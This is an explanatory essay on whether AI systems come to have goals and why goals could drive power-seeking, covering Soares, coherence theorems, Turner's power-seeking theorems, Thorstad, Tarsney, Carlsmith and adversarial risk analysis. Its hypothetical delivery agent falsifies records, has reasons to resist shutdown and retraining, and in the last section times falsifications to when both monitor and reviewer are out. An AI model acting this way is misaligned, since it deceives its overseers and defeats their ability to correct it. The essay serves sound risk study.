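In 2023, language models handled long projects badly and showed few signs of wanting anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that year in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that these were more or less the same fact. Soares defined a system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. We don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to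 the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

A chess engine meets this definition within a game of chess, because it can reach checkmate against many different replies from its opponent. A thermostat meets it less well, because it can make up for a cold draught but not for a broken boiler. The more setbacks the delivery agent can handle, the better it meets the definition.

Soares argues that long tasks in the real world bring unforeseen setbacks. A system that took up a new aim at every setback would rarely achieve the old one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same aim. He admits that this is almost a tautology, and he treats wanting as a matter of degree.

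One objection is that many long tasks can be divided into short ones. To write the long, heavily foreshadowed book series that Soares mentions, a writer can decide how the story ends, write it down, and then plant hints chapter by chapter. Most of the persistence is then in the outline. Similarly, designing a rocket on paper might take great skill but involve few surprises.

A more important objection concerns where the target is. Suppose a manager keeps asking a language model for the best next step towards some outcome, given the latest setback, and carries out each answer. Together they will pursue that outcome despite many obstacles, but tomorrow the model will help as readily with the opposite one. Critics say this is not the kind of wanting that should worry anyone. Defenders of Soares's claim reply that the combined system still wants whatever its instructions specify, and that whether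 people can see and change the target is a separate question. This reply preserves the claim but makes it less alarming, because the thing that long tasks require to hold the target fixed may be a line of text that the user can edit.

A little evidence suggests that persistence and ability go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports preliminary results from simple tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which asks AI systems to fix problems in real software. But better models tend to do better at most things, and we can't tell from this result whether the models had any goal apart from the assigned task.

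Even someone who accepts the link need not expect a disaster. A reviewer of Soares's essay points out that an AI system could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that it might put integrity first whenever the two conflict. People often do this. In principle, the goal could also be built so that deceiving people in a new situation would not seem attractive to the system.

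### The argument from coherence

A more abstract argument is meant to show that any sufficiently capable AI system will have goals, whatever its makers intend. It starts with what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent loses money because its preferences are inconsistent. Suppose that the shop's agent prefers courier A to courier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a pound each time to switch to one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to switch to C, then to B, and then back to A. It now has the same courier as before and three pounds less.

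According to the argument, an agent that avoids all such sure losses must act as if it maximised expected utility. It must behave as though it had given every outcome a number and always chose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. Supporters often cite a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which states that an agent's preferences between gambles fit this description if and only if they satisfy four conditions:

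- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.

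A very capable AI system would notice choices that guarantee a loss and stop making them. It would therefore look to us like a maximiser of expected utility and so, according to this argument, like something that pursues a goal.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah rejects the last step because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function gives a system one point whenever it does what its policy would do after everything that has happened so far, and zero otherwise. The policy then gets the maximum score by definition. A robot that only twitches maximises such a function perfectly, and so does a thermostat. The agent that lost three pounds may have placed a high value on a history with three changes of courier. If the theorem allows all of this, it does not imply that a capable system will steer the world towards any particular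 outcome.

Shah's logic is hard to fault. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez says Shah's argument misses an important connection between coherence and goals, but calls it technically sound. To conclude that a system has a goal in the ordinary sense, we need to restrict what its utility can depend on. MacDermott and colleagues faced the same problem with their measure, so they let the investigator choose outcomes that leave out the system's own actions. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

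Training may provide the restriction in practice. Developers who reward a system for how a task turns out will eliminate policies that go in circles, even if some contrived utility function ranks those policies highest. This is a good reason to expect many trained systems to pursue outcomes, but it depends on how people train AI systems, and the theorem adds little to it.

Grace (2021) defends a weaker version of the argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, claiming that coherence creates pressure towards having goals but does not guarantee them. A system that can see it is wasting what it values has a reason to make its preferences coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that this pressure might be too weak to matter and that it affects only things that already have preferences.

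The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk sure losses. He argues that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses. Other results that people cite either concern only the agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley doubts completeness more than any of the other conditions. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but she may well still have no preference. In that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness forbids.

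Such a gap seems to make her vulnerable to a money pump. She might swap the egg for the album, since she doesn't prefer the egg, and then swap the album for a slightly damaged egg, since she doesn't prefer the album to that either. She would then have something worse than she started with. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She would refuse the damaged egg because she had already given up the perfect one. If she knows in advance which trades are coming, this rule protects her from every money pump that exploits her gaps, and it never requires her to act against her preferences.

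Some defenders answer that Thornley has defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the phrase was only meant to cover results of the form "if you avoid this kind of mistake, you will have that kind of consistency". That may be a fair complaint about the definition, but it does not restore the proof that a capable system must have goals. The evidence on whether an AI system has goals comes from how its makers trained it and what it does in experiments.

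### Consciousness, competence and hostility

None of these definitions requires a machine to feel anything. Soares explicitly makes no claim about whether an AI's inner states resemble human desire, and a mouse's score would be the same whether or not it enjoyed the cheese. So someone who is certain that machines cannot be conscious can still accept that some of them have goals.

Wanting something also differs from being good at getting it. A beginner at chess may want to win as much as a grandmaster does. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by considering goal-pursuing policies at every level of success, but their measure is still poor at detecting goals that are pursued with little skill. A mouse that picks the side with the cheese 60 percent of the time scores only 0.02, although it may want the cheese as much as any other mouse. A system can also be competent without having goals.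 A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than its owner, but it does nothing to bring about any result.

To be hostile, a system would need the specific goal of harming someone. A chess engine tries to beat its opponent without aiming to hurt them, and the delivery agent that learned to falsify its records wasn't trying to hurt the customers waiting for their parcels. If such an agent harms people, it does so because pursuing its goal conflicts with their interests, and some goals hardly affect anyone.

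### Where a machine's goals come from

A goal that came from training does not depend on the user's instructions, so one way to look for it is to change the instructions and see whether the agent keeps pursuing the same end. Suppose a shop tells its agent on Monday to deliver a parcel, on Tuesday to hold one at the depot, and on Wednesday only to list late parcels. An obedient agent would change course each day. If the agent instead tries to get parcels recorded as delivered on all three days, that aim did not come from the shop.

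Users can give an agent a goal they didn't intend by saying something other than what they mean. An agent told to deliver a parcel by noon "whatever it takes" might hire a taxi for three hundred pounds. Other people can also insert a goal by putting an instruction such as "send all parcels to this address" in a web page or email that the agent reads. An agent that obeys it has a goal that neither its user nor its developers chose.

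Training can instil an unintended goal whether developers reward the wrong thing, as the shop did, or the right one, as in the coin game. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of their friends. These wants used to lead to descendants. Then people invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming at descendants as such. Soares thinks it very unlikely that a trained AI system's goal will be exactly the one its programmers intended. The example shows that a powerful selection process can miss its target, but not how often training will do so, since developers can inspect and retrain a model in ways that evolution could not.

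A means can also become hard to distinguish from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. In the invented shop, the agent's actions affect its reward only through the delivery record. Nobody could tell by watching the agent whether it cares about the record for its own sake or only as a way to get the reward. The difference would matter if the shop later stopped giving rewards, because an agent that cared about the record for its own sake would go on falsifying it.

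Language models may also pick up goals by imitation. Their training text is full of people and fictional characters who pursue goals, and a model that continues a story in a character's voice may do what that character would do. Such a goal could disappear as soon as the model takes on a different role.

Goals also differ in how long they last. The user's goal of delivering a parcel by noon ends when the customer has it, while an instruction to keep customers satisfied has no end point. A tendency that came from training lasts longer than any single task because it is stored in the model's connections. It can reappear whenever someone starts the model again, even if the model has no memory of its earlier tasks. The agent might falsify one record in the morning and another in the afternoon without any plan that connects the two.

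When people worry that an AI system will pursue "its own objectives", the most useful meaning of that phrase is an outcome that the system keeps steering towards even when the user's instruction no longer requires it and it no longer matches what the developers rewarded. The phrase cannot simply mean the reward used in training, since the system may have learned to pursue something else. The system also need not have chosen the objective for itself, just as people don't choose to be hungry, yet hunger gives them goals of their own.

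A trained system may have no single objective that fits this description. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that researchers typically describe an unintended goal as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one people intended, which assumes that the system has a utility function. *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?* suggests that humans, animals and perhaps learning systems in general instead have many separate influences on their decisions. Each grew out of past rewards and is strongest in situations like the ones that produced it. A delivery agent of this kind might be honest about most parcels and falsify the record only when one is late and the deadline is close. It would have an objective of its own in that situation, but a test in which every parcel was on time would not reveal it.

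## Why having a goal gives reasons to gain power and resist correction

A delivery agent that has to get a parcel to a customer by noon cannot do so if somebody switches it off at eleven. It therefore has a reason to stay on until the parcel arrives, even though nobody gave it that aim and it doesn't need to fear being switched off. Staying on is an instrumental goal, which is a goal an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals.

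In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully unless people design it with care. He wrote that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have certain "drives", such as tendencies to improve itself, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this argument. He wrote that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

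With more money, for example, the delivery agent could book a second courier in case the first one cancels, and with better traffic forecasts it could choose between them more wisely. If the shop retrained it only to list late parcels, fewer parcels would arrive, so the retraining would set back its current goal. Christian Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of these instrumental goals are forms of power, because they increase what the agent can bring about.

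The argument has four steps:

1. Agents with many different goals are more likely to achieve them if they stay in operation, keep those goals, and gain resources and ability.
2. A capable agent will notice this and act on it, unless it also values something that outweighs the benefit.
3. Being intelligent does not guarantee that an agent values any such thing. Bostrom calls this independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis.
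4. People can switch the agent off, retrain it or withhold resources, so they may be in its way.

It follows that a capable agent with a misaligned goal will often have reasons to gain power over people and to resist correction.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent has a reason to keep its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. An agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't irrational in this way. They may be right about what rationality requires, but an agent that chooses its actions for their effect on parcels can foresee, before anyone retrains it, that retraining will mean fewer parcels delivered. Preventing the retraining is then one more way to get parcels delivered. The philosopher J. Dmitri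 Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is sceptical of much of Bostrom's thesis but agrees that instrumental rationality favours keeping one's desires.

### A choice with four outcomes

Suppose an agent can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to a single outcome, or keep running and then pick one of three others. We know nothing about what it wants, so we draw the values of all four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so there is a three in four chance that the agent must keep running to reach the best one. If it could pick from a hundred outcomes by running instead of three, that chance would be about 99 percent.

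Whether an agent resists shutdown also depends on what it would lose by failing. Suppose its values for the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the best of the three outcomes other than shutdown is worth 0.75 on average. Suppose also that resistance succeeds with probability s and that failure leaves the agent with the worst possible value, 0. The agent will resist only if s times the value of the best of the three is greater than the value of shutdown, which happens with probability 0.75 × s. If resistance has an even chance of success, 37.5 percent of such agents resist, and if it has one chance in ten, 7.5 percent do. But if a failed attempt only leads to the same shutdown, three quarters of them resist, however small their chance of success.

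### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind about Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states, where each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. An optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible.

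They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't influence. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction keeps the result finite. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3. In the case with four outcomes, the state the agent reaches by avoiding shutdown has a power of 3/4.

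The theorem compares two actions, going left and going right, where going right gives the agent a copy of every option it would have by going left, plus others. If a reward function makes left better, swapping its rewards between matching states gives another that makes right better. So among all the rearrangements of a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left, which is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions.

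A related result is that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future avoids ending up in any given state that leads only back to itself. Programmers usually represent shutdown as such a state, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost on the left should go right under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

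These proofs assume that the agent behaves optimally in a finite, fully observable world, and they weight every rearrangement of the rewards equally. The results also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If the rewards of all states are independent and come from the same distribution, an agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to go left as right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned behaviour is rarely optimal. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

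### Systems that are trained and imperfect

The theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) requires that changing a system's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one, not that the system be optimal. Suppose a Pac-Man player values death at 10, one fruit at 5 and another at 0, and therefore runs into the ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit makes the player survive, so each setting that leads to death corresponds to two that lead to survival. If there are n distinct ways to redirect a system towards the larger set, at least n times as many settings lead there as to the smaller one. With three outcomes against one, that is again at least three quarters of settings. A system that picks outcomes at random also meets the condition, so the theorem does not require much intelligence.

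A system that can't learn to reach the larger set of outcomes doesn't satisfy this condition. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and collects treasure. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explores better will stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to look for a sword if swords are worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be easier to redirect, and therefore to produce stronger tendencies to seek power. In their view, the learning agents of 2022 were safe in this respect because they could not learn anything as complicated as preventing their own shutdown.

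The mathematical result extends to imperfect systems only if changing the reward changes what the trained system pursues. Turner and Tadepalli call it speculation that different rewards would instil different internal goals. They describe cases where the result does not apply or is no cause for concern, such as a system that always takes the same action whatever its settings, or one whose goals match human interests. Developers also do not pick a reward function at random from all possible rearrangements.

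### Does it matter where the goals come from?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting rearrangements is a poor way to predict behaviour. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the two numbers, and add blackmail and murder to the list, until most rearrangements described a criminal, but the man would be no more likely to hurt her. Likewise, we can't infer how a trained agent will behave from the number of other goals it might have had. We need to know how training forms goals, which the theorem doesn't model.

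Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find any that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney also does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he says that even a 50 percent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but counting possible goals can't establish that probability if training strongly favours some goals over others.

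Thorstad's second objection, which he calls the Dreamland Problem, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can wander through but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the four-outcome case, replacing shutdown with ten ways of counting sheep would make one of those ten the best outcome ten times in thirteen. If we accept this, we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would treat all the ways of counting sheep as much the same, the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what it would do.

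An agent that cares about parcels would surely treat ten ways of counting sheep as a single option. This weakens the counting argument but not the older, informal one. The delivery agent has a reason to avoid shutdown because fewer parcels arrive when it is off, and counting sheep delivers no parcels either. Whether an agent has this reason depends on whether its goal concerns something in the world that it can affect only by staying on.

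In a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad replies that modern language models understand instructions too well to do this. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad's reply makes it less plausible that a capable system would misunderstand the request. But a system can know what people mean and still pursue something else, and a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act. To find out how models would act, we need experiments in which they can take actions.

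Tarsney found a limit to what the thesis can predict even if goals are random. He describes an agent's position by the gambles over final outcomes that it can bring about, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that every outcome is equally likely to receive any given value. If one position offers every gamble that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because a surviving agent could still do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Tarsney also proves that if one position extends the available gambles in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

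Gallow objected that one can define "power" so that having more of it is useful by definition, which makes the thesis true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results are informative because they also concern what an agent would give up for power. But he shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with random goals will probably choose. Suppose again that there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the rest have 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless expects a value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We therefore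 can't tell which position an agent will prefer without knowing how it values the outcomes.

### How much power would an agent want?

The shop's agent might want a larger courier budget without wanting to run the country. Thorstad argues that supporters of the thesis often move too quickly from the claim that power is useful for many goals to the claims that agents will actually pursue it and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that values several things will seek only as much power as its other values allow.

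In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applies the same reasoning to the most extreme cases. A global catastrophe would frustrate many goals, so one would have to show that agents would resist shutdown even when their own actions were about to cause the catastrophe, not just that they usually benefit from staying on. According to Thorstad, Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would preserve an agent's options, since the agent would then have fewer others to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

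States are also restrained by rivals who can fight back, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Tarsney thinks the thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would be tempted to seek such power, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to try. If future AI systems live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what they do.

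An agent can also gain power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are so meek that they would each accept any topping another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any power. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and stop giving way. An AI agent with a misaligned goal is in that position whenever people try to correct it. Even a modest goal may therefore lead to a serious struggle if people are determined to stop the agent, and there may be no struggle over an ambitious goal that people have no reason to oppose.

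### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known full argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. It concerns systems that have advanced capability, plan in pursuit of objectives, and have strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. It has strategic awareness if its models of the world represent fairly accurately what it would gain by having power over people. A system without strategic awareness might benefit from power but fail to recognise this.

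His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
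5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 percent and called the estimate subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Because the estimate multiplies six probabilities, small changes in each can change the result a lot. With invented figures, six premises at 60 percent each give about 5 percent, and six at 70 percent give about 12 percent.

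Instrumental convergence mainly supports Carlsmith's premises about the difficulty of building safe systems and about systems seeking power once deployed. Carlsmith tried not to rely on models of utility maximisation, so the objections to the theorem harm his argument less than they might seem to. His argument is more vulnerable to Thorstad's point that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to conquer anyone. Carlsmith needs systems whose goals are wrong enough, and important enough to them, that taking power is worth the effort and risk. A theorem about random goals cannot settle his third premise, which concerns how hard such systems are to avoid.

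### Goals that give little reason to seek power

The argument is weakest for goals that end soon. If a shop's delivery agent cares only about a parcel due at noon, it has no reason to object to being switched off at six in the evening, though it would have a reason to object to being switched off at eleven in the morning. Even then, a long campaign to gain influence would be useless to it, because the benefits would come too late. But an agent told to keep customers satisfied has a new reason every day to stay on.

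Bounded goals also help, because an agent that has all it wants gains nothing from more. But it can rarely be certain that it has succeeded. If one courier has a 99 percent chance of delivering the parcel on time, booking a second, independent courier with the same chance raises the probability of on-time delivery to 99.99 percent. An agent that cared only about that probability would book the second courier and then a third. If it also cared even slightly about the shop's money, it would probably stop at one. Some goals work directly against gaining power. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible.

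The most promising goals are those that an agent satisfies by deferring to people. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who disputes the coherence theorems, proved a result about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent people from pressing it, or press it itself. As Thorstad explains, when six conditions hold, the agent will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered.

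An agent could fail to meet that condition in a useful way. Thorstad describes how his dog would rather eat what he picks up on a walk, other things being equal, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad asks. An AI agent with preferences like this could want to deliver parcels and also want to stop when told to. It might also dislike tampering with the button. Tarsney accepts that an agent could be averse to seeking power, but if we know nothing about its goals, an attraction to power is just as likely. Developers would therefore have to instil the aversion and check that the agent had acquired it.

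Even an agent that wants to do whatever people ask could influence what they ask for, for example by hiding a mistake that would have made them switch it off. When Nate Soares and colleagues described a correctable agent in 2015, they required it not only to tolerate being switched off but also not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. An agent would need to care about how people reach their decision as well as about obeying it.

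## How risk analysis changes when the hazard responds to defences

An agent with a reason to avoid correction also has a reason to look for gaps in the safeguards around it. The usual methods of estimating risk come from the study of hazards that don't do this, such as storms and failures of pumps and valves.

The best known of these methods is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors. An analyst lists the ways a system can fail, divides each into a sequence of steps, and uses records, tests or expert judgement to estimate how likely each step is. For each sequence, she multiplies the probabilities of the steps together, then multiplies the result by the damage the failure would cause. She adds up these figures to get the expected loss. Suppose a cooling pump fails one time in a hundred when the plant needs it, and its backup fails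 one time in fifty. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 5,000. If the plant needs cooling ten times a year and each loss of cooling costs £10 million, the expected loss is £20,000 a year.

A good analyst also allows for shared causes, such as a flood that stops both pumps. But her conclusions have no effect on the pumps. If she reports that the backup is unreliable, the main pump does not become more likely to fail while the backup is out of order.

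After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security applied probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to terrorism. Its formula multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by the consequences of success. Supporters argued that estimating what a terrorist will do is not fundamentally different from estimating what a machine or a storm will do. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) replied that it is very different, because a terrorist can investigate his options before he decides and may even learn what the analyst thinks.

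### Defending against chance and against a chooser

Risk is probabilistic when a hazard strikes by chance, regardless of the defences, and strategic when a party observes the defences and chooses its actions accordingly. Norbert Wiener had already drawn a similar distinction between nature and a scheming opponent, and Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out what it means for a defender with a limited budget. They assume that each unit of spending reduces the damage at a site by a fixed amount. The defender should then concentrate the budget on the sites where each unit reduces expected damage most if the hazard strikes by chance, but spread it to minimise the worst remaining loss if an opponent chooses where to strike.

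An invented example shows how much these policies can differ. Site A could lose 100 and site B could lose 80. The defender has 40 units to spend, and each unit reduces the loss at A by 1 or the loss at B by 2. If a storm is equally likely to hit either site, a unit spent on A reduces the expected loss by 0.5 and a unit spent on B reduces it by 1. The defender should therefore spend all 40 units on B, which reduces the loss there to zero. The expected loss is then half of A's 100, or 50.

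But if a burglar chooses the site, he goes to A and takes 100, the same as if the defender had spent nothing. She would do better to make the two sites equally attractive. If she spends x units on A and the rest on B, A can lose 100 − x and B can lose 80 − 2 × (40 − x), which comes to 2x. These are equal when x is 33⅓, and the burglar can then take about 67 from either site. She cannot do better, because moving a unit from one site to the other would raise the loss at the site it came from, and he would go there.

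This protection raises the defender's expected loss to a storm from 50 to 67. Golany and colleagues point out that the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally matches neither policy. In the example, spending in proportion to the possible losses would put about 22 units on A and 18 on B. The defender would then lose 61 on average to a storm and 78 to a burglar.

Keeping the defences secret does not change the answer. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, studied an attacker who has to choose without seeing what the defender has done. When there is only one type of resource, the best amount to spend on site i is

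x_i = max(0, (b_i − θ) / a_i)

Here b_i is what the site could lose with no defence, and a_i is how much each unit of defence reduces that loss. θ is a ceiling on the remaining losses, set so that the spending adds up to the budget. In the example θ is again 66⅔. A burglar who can't see the defences does best to pick A with probability two thirds and B with probability one third, which makes a unit of defence worth the same at either site. The defender can also use the formula as her budget grows. The first 20 units go to A, which brings its possible loss down to 80, and after that A gets two units for every one that B gets. But with several types of resource, such as guards and cameras, she may have to move some of her earlier defences when she gets more money.

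### An opponent who investigates first

Brown and Cox show that PRA can mislead a defender even if the opponent learns nothing about her analysis. In their example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared for it. She can prepare heavily for one plan, which reduces its death toll to 100,000, or partly for both, which reduces the death toll of either to 200,000.

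Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, but not whether A would. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns B will work and uses it. Otherwise he learns that B will fail and tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Preparing only for B saves 900,000 lives whenever he uses B, an average of 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000. Preparing for both saves an average of 0.6 × 800,000 through B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 through A, or 576,000 in total. An analyst using the standard method would still advise the defender to prepare only for B, predicting that the attacker will choose it because it is more likely to succeed.

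The analyst was right that B is the better plan given what both sides know at the start. Her mistake was to predict the attacker's choice from her own information, when he will act on information she does not have.

How much this matters depends on what he can find out. If he can learn only whether B's chance of success is 80 or 40 percent and whether A's is 35 or 25 percent, he will use B whatever he learns, and preparing only for B is correct. At the other extreme, he might be able to learn for certain whether each plan would work. If he uses A whenever both would work, he attacks with A 30 percent of the time and with B 42 percent of the time, and otherwise does not attack. The table gives the expected deaths in each case, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

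| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defender prepares only for B | Defender prepares for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

By Brown and Cox's numbers, the overall chance of a successful attack is 72 percent whether the attacker can investigate both plans or only plan B. When he can investigate both, he attacks less often, but every attack succeeds. The numbers therefore don't support Brown and Cox's claim that the risk is lowest in this case, which they base on the fact that he sometimes decides not to attack.

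When a defender does not know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which mathematicians call robust optimisation. Here it means preparing for both plans, which would lead to 60,000 more deaths if the attacker could learn nothing useful, but 198,000 fewer if he could investigate both.

### Estimates that change the risk

An opponent who learns an analyst's conclusion can make it wrong. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and that the attacker knows their ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. Brown and Cox call such an estimate self-defeating because, whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank as most likely will not happen.

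An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. An attacker who has no idea which attack would work may pick the one that experts think most likely to succeed. The experts' prediction would then come true even if they had made it at random, as long as the attacker believed it.

Publishing a risk estimate can therefore raise or lower the risk, which does not happen when the hazard is a pump failure. Brown and Cox suggest that a defender might even deter attackers by revealing credible information about her research and countermeasures.

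### Past records and layers of protection

When a risk analyst faces a human opponent, the analyst's records become less reliable first, because they show what the opponent chose to attempt and not everything he could have done. An AI system that pursues a misaligned goal could undermine a risk analysis in similar ways if it can detect the safeguards and they obstruct its goal.

Brown and Cox give a hypothetical example in which a defender's records mislead her about which type of attack she is more vulnerable to. Of 1,100 recorded attacks of type A, 46 percent succeeded, compared with 11 percent of 1,011 attacks of type B. Yet B was easier for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded in 50 percent of their attempts at A and in ten out of eleven attempts at B, while unskilled attackers succeeded 5 percent of the time with A and 10 percent with B. A had the higher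 overall success rate because skilled attackers nearly always used it and unskilled attackers mostly used B. If the defender strengthens her protection against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double.

The manager of the shop with the delivery agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the agent falsified 40 records last month, 36 of them in the afternoon. If a tired clerk had made these entries by accident, afternoon calls to customers would catch about nine in ten of them. The calls would catch almost none if the agent switched to the evening, and the manager might take the drop in afternoon cases as proof that they are working.

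Layers of protection also become less effective. Suppose that the shop has an automatic monitor and a human reviewer, that each is out of action one hour in ten, and that these gaps are independent. A random error has one chance in a hundred of occurring when both are out of action. An agent that could tell when both were out, and whose goal allowed it to wait, could act only during those hours, which would total about 88 a year. Each safeguard would fail no more often than before, but the analyst could no longer multiply their failure rates to find the chance that a falsified record gets through.

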